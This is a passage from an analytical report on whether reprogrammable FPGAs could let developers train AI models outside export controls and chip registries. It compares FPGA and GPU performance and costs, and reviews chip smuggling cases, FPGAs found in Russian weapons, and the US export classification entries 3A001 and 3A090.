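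The gap in arithmetic is wider. Trainium2 has a peak of 667 trillion 16-bit operations per second and Ironwood 2,307 trillion. A smaller AMD card, the Alveo U50, has 5,952 hardened multiplier blocks. If every block completed a multiplication and an addition in each cycle at 300 MHz, the blocks alone would perform 3.6 trillion operations per second. Trainium2's peak is nearly 190 times higher. Few real circuits would use every block in every cycle, and the designs that Boutros and colleagues tested ran at 186 to 345 MHz. Devices with built-in AI processors can do much more arithmetic than the U50's multipliers.

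Training also needs memory for more than the weights. The usual method keeps running averages of past corrections for each weight, and *NeuronFabric* (2026), a design for training on a chip, allows ten bytes per weight in total. At that rate, a model with 70 billion weights needs 700 gigabytes, not counting intermediate results. The U50 has 28.4 megabytes of on-chip memory, so holding the model without using slower external memory would take about 25,000 U50s.

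### What people have run on FPGAs

Microsoft is the best-known user of FPGAs for AI at scale. Its Catapult programme installed them throughout its data centres to speed up large services. A later system, Brainwave, ran neural networks in real time for Bing search and the Azure cloud, splitting each model across several FPGAs. Because FPGAs are reprogrammable, Microsoft was also able to design its own number format, in which a block of values shares one exponent. According to Patel and Singh, this format was about as accurate as bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, at about a third of the cost. Brainwave ran models that had already been trained, so its success is evidence about inference, not training.

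Researchers have since run language models on FPGAs. DFX, a machine with four U280 cards, ran GPT-2, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion weights, at about 120 tokens per second. FlightLLM ran Llama 2 7B on one U280 with six times the energy efficiency of Nvidia's V100S GPU and 1.8 times as many tokens per dollar. On a newer AMD board, it was 1.2 times as fast as an Nvidia A100.

The test conditions behind those results favour the FPGA. The tests served one user at a time, which leaves most of a GPU's arithmetic capacity idle, whereas a commercial service would normally group many users' requests. Both GPUs are also at least two generations old. *SpeedLLM* (2025) reports a speed-up of up to 4.8 times on a U280, but only over an unoptimised version of the same FPGA design. Its model had 15 million weights, which is very small for a language model.

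Published work on training AI with FPGAs consists of small experiments. In *Ultra Memory-Efficient On-FPGA Training of Transformers via Tensor-Compressed Optimization*, Tian, Lu and colleagues (2025) present what they call the first FPGA accelerator for training a complete transformer, the type of network behind current language models. Their largest model had about 23 million weights and was trained to sort and label short requests from people booking flights.

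Even this was too big for the memory on a U50 chip, so they replaced each table of weights with a chain of small tables that multiply out to a table of the original size. They trained the small tables directly, without ever storing the full ones. The replacement for a 768 by 768 table has 4,896 entries instead of 589,824. Accuracy hardly changed, and the largest model shrank from 93.5 megabytes to 1.8.

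Tian and colleagues compared the design with an Nvidia RTX 3090, a gaming graphics card. For the largest model, one pass through the training data took 482 seconds on the FPGA and 108 seconds on the GPU, which ran ordinary uncompressed training. The FPGA drew 27 watts and the GPU 152, so the FPGA used about a fifth less energy. The paper's headline fourfold energy saving comes from a comparison with a GPU running the compressed method, which is poorly suited to GPUs. The FPGA timings and power figures come from the design software's reports.

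The FPGA circuit used 2,396 multiplier blocks at 100 MHz. At one multiplication and one addition per block per cycle, it could do at most about 4.8 × 10^11 operations per second. Training the smallest model took forty passes of 191 seconds each, so it used at most about 4 × 10^15 operations. A run of 10^25 operations, the size used in the example below, would be more than two billion times larger.

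Other experiments are even smaller. Tian and colleagues mention an FPGA that trained the image network ResNet-20 with 4.5 times the energy efficiency of an Nvidia V100, but that network is at least 41 times smaller than their own. *NeuronFabric* proposes training a transformer with 334,000 weights on text by Shakespeare, but includes no FPGA measurements yet.

*FPDeep* (2019) is the best evidence for training on FPGAs. It spreads the training of an image network over a cluster of FPGAs, which pass data directly from one to the next. It claims about the same performance as a GPU cluster of similar size and technology, with far better power efficiency. But the comparison covers only image networks and GPUs from the 2010s, and GPU makers have since devoted much more of each chip to matrix arithmetic.

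*FPDeep* also identifies the links between FPGAs as the limiting factor, and large language models would make that worse. In the simplest way of dividing up training, every device holds a copy of the model, works on its own examples and then exchanges corrections with the others. The amount of data each device must exchange depends on the model's size, not the device's speed. An FPGA with a twentieth of a GPU's arithmetic speed would therefore need links as fast as the GPU's to finish the exchange in the same time, and there would be twenty times as many devices to connect. Engineers can reduce this traffic by splitting the model across devices, as *FPDeep* does, but the devices then have to pass intermediate results to each other.

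There appears to be no public record of anyone training a large language model on FPGAs. The Atlantic Council study lists AI training among the uses of FPGAs in data centres. That is true of experiments like these and perhaps of supporting work such as preparing data. Patel and Singh conclude that FPGAs cannot approach the training speed of Nvidia's H100 or B200. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025), another survey, says FPGAs are used less often for full training than for inference, and suggests leaving training to GPUs and TPUs.

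### Software and compile times

A GPU programmer can try a new kind of layer by writing a few lines of code, and can usually run them within minutes. On an FPGA, the same change may require a new circuit. Some tools let engineers describe the circuit in C++ instead of a hardware description language, but the vendor's software often still takes hours to produce the configuration file for a large device. If the finished layout misses the intended clock speed, the engineer revises the design and runs the software again.

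Training on FPGAs takes more engineering work than inference does, because engineers also have to build the backward calculation for every operation and the step that updates the weights, and control rounding errors throughout. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* lists this complexity and the speed at which training methods change among the main barriers to training on FPGAs.

Engineers can avoid most of the recompiling by loading a general matrix processor onto the FPGA and writing software for that, but they lose much of the benefit of a tailored circuit and end up with something like a GPU made from slower parts. Compile time also mainly slows development. Once a training circuit works, its owner can load the same configuration file onto any number of identical devices, so a well-funded team that settled on one model design could face this delay only once.

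### An example with 200,000 devices

Consider a training run of 10^25 operations. Patel and Singh estimate that Meta's Llama 3 70B, released in 2024, took 6.3 × 10^24, and cite public estimates of about 10^25 for GPT-4. If a run needs *C* operations and each device completes *r* useful operations per second, finishing in *t* seconds takes

$$N = \frac{C}{r\,t}$$

devices. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second each, 10,000 GPUs would finish in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. That rate is reasonable for current hardware, since it is 60 per cent of Trainium2's peak and 17 per cent of Ironwood's.

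Suppose first that each FPGA delivers 2 × 10^13. This assumes a device with plenty of hardened AI circuitry and software that uses it well, and no published training experiment confirms that figure. The developer would then need 200,000 FPGAs to finish in the same time. *SpeedLLM* prices a U280 at about $8,000. At that price the order would cost $1.6 billion, or $2 billion if a more capable device costs $10,000.

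Published results for ordinary FPGAs suggest much lower rates. The fastest design in the study by Boutros and colleagues reached about 3 × 10^12 operations per second on batches of images, and that was for low-precision inference. The circuit built by Tian and colleagues could do at most 4.8 × 10^11. The table shows what each rate would imply at the U280's price.

| Useful operations per second | Basis | FPGAs for a 29-day run | Cost at $8,000 each |
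|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^13 | Assumed, for an AI-oriented device | 200,000 | $1.6 billion |
| 3 × 10^12 | Inference on image networks, Boutros and colleagues | 1.3 million | About $11 billion |
| 4.8 × 10^11 | Upper limit for the training circuit, Tian and colleagues | 8.3 million | About $67 billion |

The last row understates what FPGAs in general can do, because Tian and colleagues designed for low power and small memory and left much of the chip unused. The middle row uses a chip from the 2010s. A determined buyer in 2026 would probably get closer to the first row, and would need half as many devices if each were twice as fast as that row assumes. None of the three rows includes servers, networking or the engineers' time.

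These orders are very large relative to the FPGA market. The Atlantic Council study, citing AMD, puts the whole market at about $10 billion a year. (It calls this 0.02 per cent of worldwide chip sales of $697 billion, but those totals give about 1.4 per cent.) Even the cheapest case would take 16 per cent of a year's sales, and the middle case would take slightly more than a full year's sales. The orders would take an even larger share of suitable devices, since the $10 billion also covers small parts for cars, radios and instruments. Most FPGAs on sale are made on older processes, typically 16 to 28 nm.

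The buyer would not save money either. If twenty FPGAs replace one GPU, the FPGAs cost $160,000, more than nine times the $17,000 that *SpeedLLM* gives for an A100. They would also use more electricity. At 75 watts each, the limit of the U50 card, 200,000 FPGAs would draw 15 megawatts, while 10,000 accelerators like Ironwood, at about 600 watts each, would draw 6. A faster FPGA would probably need more than 75 watts. The buyer could use fewer FPGAs and train for longer, but 20,000 FPGAs would take more than nine months, and competitors would have moved on to newer models by then.

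### Smaller runs, fine-tuning and inference

A smaller training run needs proportionally fewer devices. The next table keeps the 29-day schedule and uses Patel and Singh's figures for three real models. It gives device counts at both the assumed FPGA rate and the lower rate from Boutros and colleagues.

| Training run | Operations | GPUs | FPGAs at 2 × 10^13 | FPGAs at 3 × 10^12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
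| The example above | 10^25 | 10,000 | 200,000 | 1.3 million |
| Llama 3 8B (2024) | 7.2 × 10^23 | 720 | 14,400 | 96,000 |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3.1 × 10^23 | 310 | 6,200 | 41,000 |
| Llama 2 7B (2023) | 8.4 × 10^22 | 84 | 1,700 | 11,000 |

At the higher rate, the FPGAs for a model like Llama 2 7B would cost about $13 million. A government or a large company could afford that, and the order would be about 0.1% of the yearly market. Buying them would still be a strange choice for anyone able to obtain 84 GPUs. These figures also hold only if 1,700 FPGAs can work together on a language model as efficiently as the GPUs, which no published experiment has tested.

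Fine-tuning, which adjusts a finished model with a modest amount of new data, needs far less computing. A common rule of thumb for training is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where *N* is now the number of weights and *D* the number of tokens. Fine-tuning all of Llama 2 7B on 100 million tokens takes about 4 × 10^18 operations. One FPGA would need a little over two days at the higher rate and about sixteen at the lower one. Memory becomes the harder problem, because ten bytes per weight comes to 67 gigabytes, and the work would probably have to be spread over several cards. Low-rank adapters, the small add-on tables that Taalas's chip also allows, make this much easier. The original weights stay fixed, so the system needs the extra memory for past corrections only for the adapters.

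*InstantFT* (2025) describes a method that fine-tunes an image network in less than a second on a small AMD FPGA. It attaches every adapter directly to the last layer, so the FPGA can update them all at once without working backwards through the whole network. The network resembles LeNet-5, a 1990s design that is tiny by current standards. Judging by arithmetic capacity alone, though, a few FPGA cards should be enough to fine-tune a language model with several billion weights.

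FPGAs are most competitive in inference for a single user. A current accelerator's advantage over a U280 is then roughly the ratio of their memory bandwidths, which is 6 for Trainium2 and 16 for Ironwood. The advantage grows as a service processes more requests together, because each weight read from memory is used in more calculations and arithmetic speed becomes the limit again. A modest number of FPGAs could therefore run a small or medium-sized model for a few users at a time, including a model trained by someone else on GPUs.

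## Whether reprogrammability makes diversion easier

FPGAs are poorly suited to training, but an owner can reprogram one sold for radio equipment into an AI accelerator without changing its appearance. A developer who wanted to avoid oversight might accept a slow chip if nobody was tracking it. Whether reprogrammability would help depends on the kind of diversion and on whether GPUs, whose circuits never change, can already be diverted in the same way.

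### Diversion of place, use and design

Diversion means moving a chip to a place, owner or use other than the declared or permitted one. It takes several forms, which leave different evidence.

**Diversion of place or owner** gives an unchanged chip to someone who should not have it. A company might declare that its servers are going to Malaysia and then send them on to Shanghai. This is ordinary smuggling, and the evidence is physical or on paper, such as shipping documents, serial numbers or a machine in the wrong building.

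In **diversion of use**, the chip stays with its declared owner at its declared address but is used for a different purpose. A data centre that bought GPUs for weather forecasting might train a language model on them. Renting chips to a remote customer is similar, because the chip stays where it is and only the user changes. US controls long applied to shipments rather than rentals, so a Chinese company could lawfully rent chips in Malaysia that it was not allowed to import. On 16 November 2026 the US government issued a rule requiring overseas data centres to identify their end users if they serve companies in China, Russia and certain other countries, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*.

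Diversion of design happens before the chip exists. A customer might tell a foundry that a layout is for a networking chip when it is for an AI accelerator. The customer could also conceal who will receive the chips. The US Bureau of Industry and Security saw this risk in the Chinese designer Sophgo, citing possible diversion to Huawei.

The owner of an FPGA can change its circuit after the sale without lying to anyone. Someone who wants a different circuit in a custom chip has to order a new chip from a foundry, and has to lie to the foundry to hide the circuit's purpose. A change that would require diversion of design with a custom chip therefore requires only diversion of use with an FPGA. If reprogrammability makes diversion easier, this is the most likely way.

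### The argument for concern

The argument that FPGAs weaken oversight of AI training has four premises:

1. An owner can turn an FPGA bought for another purpose to AI training.
2. The FPGA trains well enough to matter.
3. The change leaves no outward trace.
4. FPGAs escape the tracking that applies to AI chips.

If all four premises are true, a developer could assemble a large stock of FPGAs under a harmless description and train a model on them unnoticed. But the conclusion is that reprogrammability makes this *easier*, so the natural comparison is with GPUs, which the developer would otherwise use. A premise that is equally true of GPUs may describe a serious problem for oversight, but it gives no reason to worry more about FPGAs.

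### Whether a diverted FPGA could train a useful model

Small training experiments by Tian and colleagues, among others, show that an FPGA can train a neural network. Whether a particular FPGA can do so depends partly on its board. The FPGA in a radio unit sits on a board designed for radio signals, with only as much memory as the radio needs and few fast links to other devices. Equipment makers can also set many FPGAs to accept only configuration files they have signed.

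These limits matter much less for accelerator cards such as AMD's U280, which have their own fast memory and plug into ordinary servers. Someone who planned from the start to train on FPGAs would presumably buy cards. So the first premise is true of cards and of almost all data-centre GPUs, but mostly false of FPGAs already built into other equipment.

Performance is a bigger obstacle, since a run of 10^25 operations would take about 200,000 FPGAs even on a generous assumption about their speed. One reply is that a developer who cannot buy GPUs would settle for FPGAs, however much slower they are.

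Such a developer usually has other options, though. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes several that were open to Chinese companies. Nvidia and AMD designed GPUs that fell just below the export limits, and the Chinese company DeepSeek used one of them, the H800, for its language model. Companies could also rent computing power abroad, and Huawei makes its own AI chips. Each of these would be a better way to train a large model than buying FPGAs.

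Another reply is that a few FPGA cards could probably fine-tune a medium-sized model, which someone might then use to do real harm. But a gaming graphics card can also do this. The AI work that FPGAs do tolerably well is mostly small enough that Sastry and colleagues would not regulate it, so a chip registry would probably not cover it.

### Whether anyone would notice

A reconfigured FPGA has the same serial number, address and appearance as before. An inspector who came to count devices would find nothing wrong.

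A large training run is harder to overlook. Two hundred thousand FPGAs would need servers, cooling, fast connections and many megawatts of power. If they had started out in thousands of different places, someone would also have to divert them to one site and explain the shipments. The claim that reprogrammability makes diversion easier is most plausible for an owner who already has many FPGAs in one data centre, as Microsoft did with its Catapult programme. The power and networking would already be there, and a visitor would see little change.

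The same is true of GPUs. A company with ten thousand GPUs for inference can start a training run on them by launching a different program, without first spending months developing a new circuit. In both cases, an inspector would need a way to monitor the work itself, because the hardware looks the same whatever it is computing.

FPGAs and GPUs differ more in how easy they are to track. A large order for FPGAs is much weaker evidence of AI work than a large order for data-centre GPUs, and resale makes the records less reliable over time. The fourth premise therefore has some merit.

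One objection is that governments don't have to track chips by name. Since 2023, US export controls have taken total processing performance into account, which lets officials compare different types of chip by computing power. Such a rule can cover an FPGA with powerful built-in AI processors. The best reply is that the rule applies to each chip separately, so a buyer could accumulate many weaker chips that each fall below the limit.

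But the weaker each device is, the more devices a training run needs. Buying enough ordinary FPGAs for the run of 10^25 operations could take more than a year of worldwide sales, which would be very conspicuous. The second and fourth premises are therefore in tension, because FPGAs that are good enough at AI to be useful for training tend to look like AI chips by any measure of performance.

An order for the about 1,700 FPGAs that might train a model like Llama 2 7B could well attract no attention, but the 84 GPUs that could do the same job are not very hard to hide either.

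### Five hard cases

The following table applies the three kinds of diversion to hardware that a registry might struggle to classify.

| Hardware | Place or owner | Use | Design |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPGAs in telecom base stations | Yes, through resale | Yes, but hardly for training | No false order needed, since the owner sets the circuit |
| A trading firm's FPGA cards | Yes | Yes, for small AI jobs | No false order needed, since the owner sets the circuit |
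| An inference-only ASIC | Yes | Yes, with new software | Yes, by misdescribing the chip to the foundry |
| A chip built for one model | Yes | Only other uses of the same model | Yes, by ordering a different model |
| Idle GPUs | Yes | Yes, with new software | No, since the buyer receives a standard part |

**Telecom base stations** contain many FPGAs in total, but an operator would struggle to use them as a hidden supercomputer, mainly because they are spread across a country. Suppose an operator trained a model like Llama 2 7B, with each site working on its own examples and sending its corrections to the others at each step. The corrections come to about 13.4 gigabytes, which takes nearly 11 seconds to send over a link of 10 gigabits per second. Training on two trillion tokens, four million at a time, takes 500,000 steps, so each site would spend about 62 days just sending data over a link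 that its phone customers were also using.

Exchanging corrections less often would cut this delay, but each site would still need about 67 gigabytes of fast memory to train a full copy of the model, far more than a radio unit would need for its own work. A more realistic concern is that someone resells the FPGAs when operators replace old equipment, which would be diversion of place or owner.

**A trading firm's FPGA cards** are a better candidate for diversion. Some firms use them to react to market prices in less than a millionth of a second. The cards are already in servers, often near an exchange, and the firm employs people who can design circuits for them. It could use them to run a small language model or perhaps fine-tune one.

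The firm has little reason to do so, because it can usually buy GPUs. The Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, for instance, built a cluster of about 10,000 Nvidia A100 GPUs for its trading research and founded DeepSeek in 2023. High-Flyer moved into AI development openly, and its GPUs made the move easy.

An inference-only ASIC such as Jalapeño might be usable for training, but mislabeling is the bigger risk. If a government exempted inference chips from its registry, designers would have an incentive to describe chips as inference-only while including the fast links and memory that training needs. The foundry would have the layout, but might not have the expertise or any reason to question the description.

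A chip built for one model, like Taalas's HC1, cannot train another model. Smuggling it would amount to smuggling a copy of that model. This hardly matters with HC1, since anyone can download Llama 3.1 8B, but it would matter if a company built a secret model into a chip. A customer could also divert the design by declaring one model and ordering a chip containing another, and the two layouts might look much alike to the foundry.

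**Idle GPUs** are the easiest chips to divert to another use. A cloud company may own enough GPUs for its busiest hours and leave many unused at night. It could train a model on the spare ones without rewriting any circuits, and every registry entry, including the owner, address and chip model number, would still be correct. GPUs offer more opportunity for undeclared training than any FPGA even though their circuits are fixed, so changeable circuits are not the main source of risk.

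### GPU smuggling cases

The GPU cases that prosecutors have brought mostly concern where the chips went and who received them. In November 2026 the US Justice and Commerce departments counted 17 defendants in six investigations into the alleged smuggling of semiconductors worth billions of dollars, according to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*.

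Cases in Singapore show how such schemes allegedly work. Police raided 22 locations in February 2025 after an anonymous tip, and prosecutors charged three men with fraud. According to CNA's *Probe on Nvidia exports*, the charges concern false statements to server suppliers about who the final user would be. Dell and Supermicro supplied the servers, which went from Singapore to Malaysia. Singapore's law minister said at the time that he did not know whether they had stayed there.

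Prosecutors later added 41 charges over 917 servers that two companies bought in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that the wider case now involves five people and six companies. The charges are unproven, but if the allegations are true, the people involved needed only false paperwork and a chain of intermediaries, and did not modify the chips.

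### The Megaspeed investigation

The best-known current investigation concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that runs data centres in South-East Asia and rents out computing power. It was Nvidia's largest customer in the region. The Business Times' *How did Nvidia omit and deflect on Megaspeed for a year?* puts its imports of Nvidia hardware at around $2 billion, while Scripps News' *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* cites trade records of more than $4 billion in purchases.

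Part of Megaspeed's business was open and apparently lawful. In January 2024 it agreed to rent computing power to a unit of the Chinese company Alibaba, a kind of arrangement the US government had historically allowed. Megaspeed is suspected of also sending chips to China. Three governments have investigated, and by December 2026 none had charged the company.

| Government | Suspicion | Outcome so far |
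|---|---|---|
| United States | Megaspeed diverted AI chips to China | Criminal investigation continues, and the company is on a trade blacklist |
| Singapore | Companies including Megaspeed made false declarations about servers sent to Malaysia | Not enough evidence against Megaspeed's former chief executive, but the investigation of the company and six other people continues |
| Malaysia | Megaspeed's local subsidiary re-exported chips | No finding of illegal exports |

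On 23 November 2026 the US Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other companies on its Entity List, so they now need a licence to receive US goods and will probably not get one. The department cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that the department did not claim any diversion had occurred. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and has hired a US law firm to count its GPUs. According to Fakti.bg's *Nvidia scandal widens*, Alibaba says the listing of its subsidiary Apex Enterprise Solutions, one of the other six companies, was a mistake.

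Singapore's finding is also narrow. Police concluded in February 2026 that they had insufficient evidence that the former chief executive had committed offences over the declarations. But they gave her a stern warning for providing inaccurate information that played down her role in Megaspeed, as The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences* reports. The Singapore authorities said they had repeatedly asked for US help in obtaining information from Supermicro and had received little. Malaysia's prime minister said there was no evidence that the hardware had left his country.

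The investigation has already shown how hard it is to keep track of GPUs. Nvidia inspected Megaspeed's sites and said several times in late 2025 that the chips were where they should be. Bloomberg then compared trade records from Malaysia and Indonesia with what Nvidia had told the US government. According to The Business Times, Megaspeed's subsidiaries had imported tens of thousands more chips than Nvidia had reported seeing in the data centres. Nvidia visited separate warehouses and confirmed that they held boards with the chips, but did not disclose how many. The missing chips may therefore all have been idle, or some may have been idle and others smuggled.

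Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no sell" list in June 2025. In November, The Business Times reports, a Megaspeed subsidiary still imported 17,544 Blackwell chips, Nvidia's most advanced at the time, in servers from a company that assembles Nvidia hardware. Nvidia's general counsel later indicated that Nvidia might not have told such companies about the block. In this case, a single manufacturer did not control where its expensive, easily recognised products went, even though it had already stopped trusting the customer.

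Bloomberg also found filings that placed Blackwell machines in a Shanghai data centre project linked to Megaspeed's former chief executive. According to Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia Pares Gains As Report Traces Shipment Of Restricted AI Blackwell Chips* (2026), which summarises the report, one Chinese company pledged a GB300 NVL72 rack as collateral for a $14 million loan. Bloomberg traced the rack's serial number to the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte through a public warranty database. Gigabyte said it complies with the law.

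The filings are good evidence that the machine was in China but weaker evidence of who sent it there. The Business Times describes the chips as smuggled, while Freedom Bunker says it was unclear whether they had US authorisation. Bloomberg said it had no evidence that Megaspeed itself had diverted hardware to the site.

The rack also gives a rough idea of the incentives. If each of its 72 GPUs completes 10^15 useful operations per second, about 40 per cent of its peak for 16-bit arithmetic, the rack could do a training run the size of Llama 2 7B's in about two weeks. Matching its speed would take 3,600 FPGAs, even at the optimistic rate of 2 × 10^13 operations per second, and these would cost about $29 million at the U280's price. The $14 million loan is a poor guide to the value of the rack, but even a buyer who paid that much for a diverted one would spend about half as much as on FPGAs,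 and would not have to develop a training system that nobody has yet shown to work.

### FPGAs in Russian weapons

Extensive evidence shows FPGAs reaching users whom governments wanted to keep them from, but it comes from weapons. The US has prohibited all exports of FPGAs to Russia since 2022. The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, found that in the first two years of the full-scale war in Ukraine, Russian buyers still brought in Xilinx products worth at least $216 million and Altera products worth $120 million. Xilinx, now part of AMD, and Altera are the two best-known FPGA makers.

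Investigators have also found individual devices in wreckage or traced them through trade records.

| Weapon | Programmable part | What investigators know about its supply |
|---|---|---|
| Kh-101 cruise missile | A Xilinx Virtex FPGA | Made in 2009 |
| Zircon missile | An Altera programmable chip | Route unknown |
| Iskander-1000 ballistic missile | FPGAs, among 140 identified components | 63 of the 140 components came from US manufacturers |
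| Orlan-10 drone | A Xilinx Spartan-6 FPGA | Probably deliveries to St Petersburg in 2019 |

The Kh-101 entry comes from *Missile Kh-101* (Ukraine's Defence Intelligence, 2024), part of a public database of recovered components. Business Standard's *US-made electronics found in Russian missiles* covers the Zircon and stresses that finding a part does not show that its maker knowingly supplied it. For the Iskander-1000, TechRadar's *AMD FPGA and Micron memory found in Russia's Iskander-1000 ballistic missile* gives the Ukrainian total for all components but no separate count of FPGAs.

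Trade records give only partial evidence of how chips for the Orlan-10 drone were acquired. CNS, a US centre for research on weapons proliferation, found two deliveries of Spartan-6 FPGAs in May and October 2019 and linked them to an address in the same district of St Petersburg as the drone's manufacturer. The records listed one supplier as a freight forwarder in Singapore and the other as "Not Available". CNS considers it highly likely that this was one way of acquiring chips for the drone. The deliveries predate the 2022 ban, so they may not have broken any rule on FPGAs at the time.

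Trading companies have been an important channel since the ban. The main example in Albright and Faragasso's *Russian Company Elmak Procures “High Priority” Items for Russia’s War Efforts* is the Russian trading company Elmak, which imported more than $5 million worth of Western electronics, almost all through China. Other routes run through Hong Kong and Turkey. TechRadar's *Ukraine claims it found over 5,000 foreign-made components in over 200 Russian* (2026) cites an investigation that found nearly 800,000 shipments of restricted goods to Russia between 2022 and 2024, worth close to $4 billion. The average shipment was worth about $5,000, so officials had to find a very large number of small shipments.

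These channels can also be fast. The Kyiv Independent's *Freshly made European, American components found in Russian drones attacking Ukraine* (2026) reports that a drone Ukraine shot down in August 2026 contained a microcontroller made that February. The microcontroller is a cheap general-purpose chip with a fixed circuit, and it was diverted as easily as any FPGA.

Reprogrammability helps explain why FPGAs are hard to control. The same part has so many civilian uses that a buyer can easily give a believable reason for wanting it. But this helps with diversion to a different place or owner, and the same is true of microcontrollers, memory chips and other common parts. A weapons maker who obtains an FPGA uses it for signal processing or guidance, much as a civilian engineer would, and doesn't need to disguise it as one thing and later turn it into another.

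The quantities are also much smaller than large-scale AI training would require. A missile may need only a few FPGAs, some of them very old. The Virtex family in the Kh-101 dates from the late 1990s and has no hardened multipliers, which makes it almost useless for neural networks. Even on the unrealistic assumption that the full $336 million The Insider counted went to U280 cards at $8,000 each, Russian importers would have received 42,000 cards in two years, about a fifth of what the run of 10^25 operations would need.

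None of these investigations, prosecutions or component counts includes a case of FPGAs diverted to AI training. This is only weak evidence that it has never happened, because the investigators were looking for Nvidia servers or examining missile parts and could easily have missed a small project. But someone who wanted to train a model would also have little reason to ask a smuggling network for FPGAs, since the networks that supply them can also supply AI hardware with fixed circuits. Ukrainian officials say, for example, that they recovered an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer built around a GPU, from a Russian cruise missile.

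## How export rules classify reprogrammable chips

The US ban on sending FPGAs to Russia covers every model. For China and most other countries, an exporter has to look up the particular device in the Commerce Control List, where the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, describes goods that may need an export licence. Two entries can apply to an FPGA. The older one, 3A001.a.7, concerns how much data a programmable device can take in and send out. The newer one, 3A090, concerns computing power, and BIS wrote it with AI chips in mind. It requires a single figure for a chip's peak performance, which is hard to give for an FPGA because the owner chooses the circuit.

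### The entry for programmable logic

Entry 3A001.a.7 applies to field-programmable logic devices, meaning FPGAs and some simpler related devices. It controls a device based on its number of inputs and outputs and the speed of its serial links. These measures suit parts for radar or communications equipment, which have to handle signals on many channels at once, but they are poor indicators of how well a part could train a neural network.

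Intel, for example, lists its large Stratix 10 GX 2800 FPGA under 3A001.a.7.b, which is based on link speed, regardless of how many multipliers the chip has. Its 96 serial links run at up to 28.3 gigabits per second each, or about 2.7 terabits per second together.

A correction in the Federal Register (2020) removed simple programmable logic devices from the note on what 3A001.a.7 includes. It also changed a nearby entry, 3A001.a.14, to cover chips that the user can program to perform certain functions as well as chips that already perform them. So BIS was already classifying some chips by what their users could program them to do before it began to control AI chips.

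### The entry for AI chips

BIS added 3A090 in October 2022. The first version covered chips that met minimums for both computing power and link speed. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), the link-speed minimum applied to chips that had, or were programmable to have, a total transfer rate of at least 600 gigabytes per second to and from chips other than volatile memory. With every serial link at top speed, the Stratix 10 GX 2800 would move about 680 gigabytes per second, counting both directions, and would have met the minimum for link speed but not for computing power.

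Nvidia then designed GPUs for China, such as the H800, that stayed just below the limits. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) found that some chips outside the entry were nearly as good for training AI models (BIS, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, 2025). In October 2023 it therefore replaced the original test with simpler paragraphs that leave out link speed and the phrase "programmable to have" (BIS, 2023).

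The Bureau of Industry and Security republished the whole entry in February 2025 to correct an error in its licence table. Its main measure is total processing performance (TPP):

$$\text{TPP} = \sum_i 2 \times M_i \times b_i$$

For each processing unit *i* on the chip, *M_i* is the peak number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions, and *b_i* is the bit length of the longer of the two numbers that the unit multiplies. The formula includes a factor of 2 because datasheets conventionally count one multiply-and-add step as two operations. A chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second has a TPP of 4,800, and so does one that performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations.

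The other measure, performance density, takes account of size:

$$\text{performance density} = \frac{\text{TPP}}{A}$$

*A* is the total area, in square millimetres, of the chip's logic dies that use non-planar transistors, the raised kind that foundries introduced at around 16 nm. A chip falls under 3A090 if it meets the conditions in any row of this table.

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
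|---|---|---|
| a.1 | 4,800 or more | Any |
| a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| b.1 | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

A chip with a TPP of 2,000 on a die of 300 square millimetres has a density of 6.7, which puts it in paragraph a.2. On 500 square millimetres the density is 4, which puts the chip in b.2, and on 700 it is 2.9, which leaves the chip outside the entry. The density limits cover small, powerful chips that a buyer could combine in large numbers.

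The density thresholds are unlikely to catch many FPGAs. The area used to calculate density includes the whole logic die, and most of an FPGA's die is switches and wiring, which lowers its density. Many FPGAs still on sale also use older, planar transistors. For those chips the area *A* is zero, so the formula gives no density and only the 4,800 threshold applies.

Entry 3A090 can still cover FPGAs. In a note to the entry, BIS lists "field-programmable logic devices (FPLDs)" alongside GPUs, TPUs and ASICs. It also lists "adaptive processors", a term close to AMD's name for its Versal devices, "adaptive SoCs". In 2023 BIS added paragraphs ending in ".z" to nine entries, including the older 3A001, for goods that also reach the performance levels in 3A090. An FPGA with fast links and enough computing power would fall under 3A001.z, so an exporter can't argue that only the older entry applies.

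Another note exempts chips with a TPP below 4,800 if their makers neither designed nor marketed them for data centres. This was presumably meant for gaming graphics cards and similar products, but it can treat nearly identical FPGAs differently. A maker may sell much the same die as a part for radio equipment and on an accelerator card for servers. If its TPP were 2,000 and its density high enough, the card would need a licence for China under 3A090 and the radio part would not, although their owners could program both with the same circuits.

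### Peak performance without a fixed circuit

A GPU's masks determine how many arithmetic units it has, and its maker sets the clock speed. Together these fix the chip's peak rate, which software cannot exceed. Nvidia's H100 has a TPP of about 16,000, equivalent to 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second. This TPP follows from a calculation by the news site TechCrunch, repeated in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), that about 750 H100s reach a combined TPP of 12 million.

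An FPGA has no comparable number. At 300 MHz, the hardened multiplier blocks in AMD's Alveo U50 card can complete at most 1.79 trillion multiply-and-add steps per second, so for 16-bit numbers

$$\text{TPP} = 2 \times 1.79 \times 16 \approx 57$$

Each input to this calculation is open to dispute:

- **Clock speed.** The circuit an engineer loads largely determines how fast the clock can run. The designs that Boutros and colleagues compiled, on a different FPGA, ran at 186 to 345 MHz. Over that range the U50's TPP would vary from 35 to 66.
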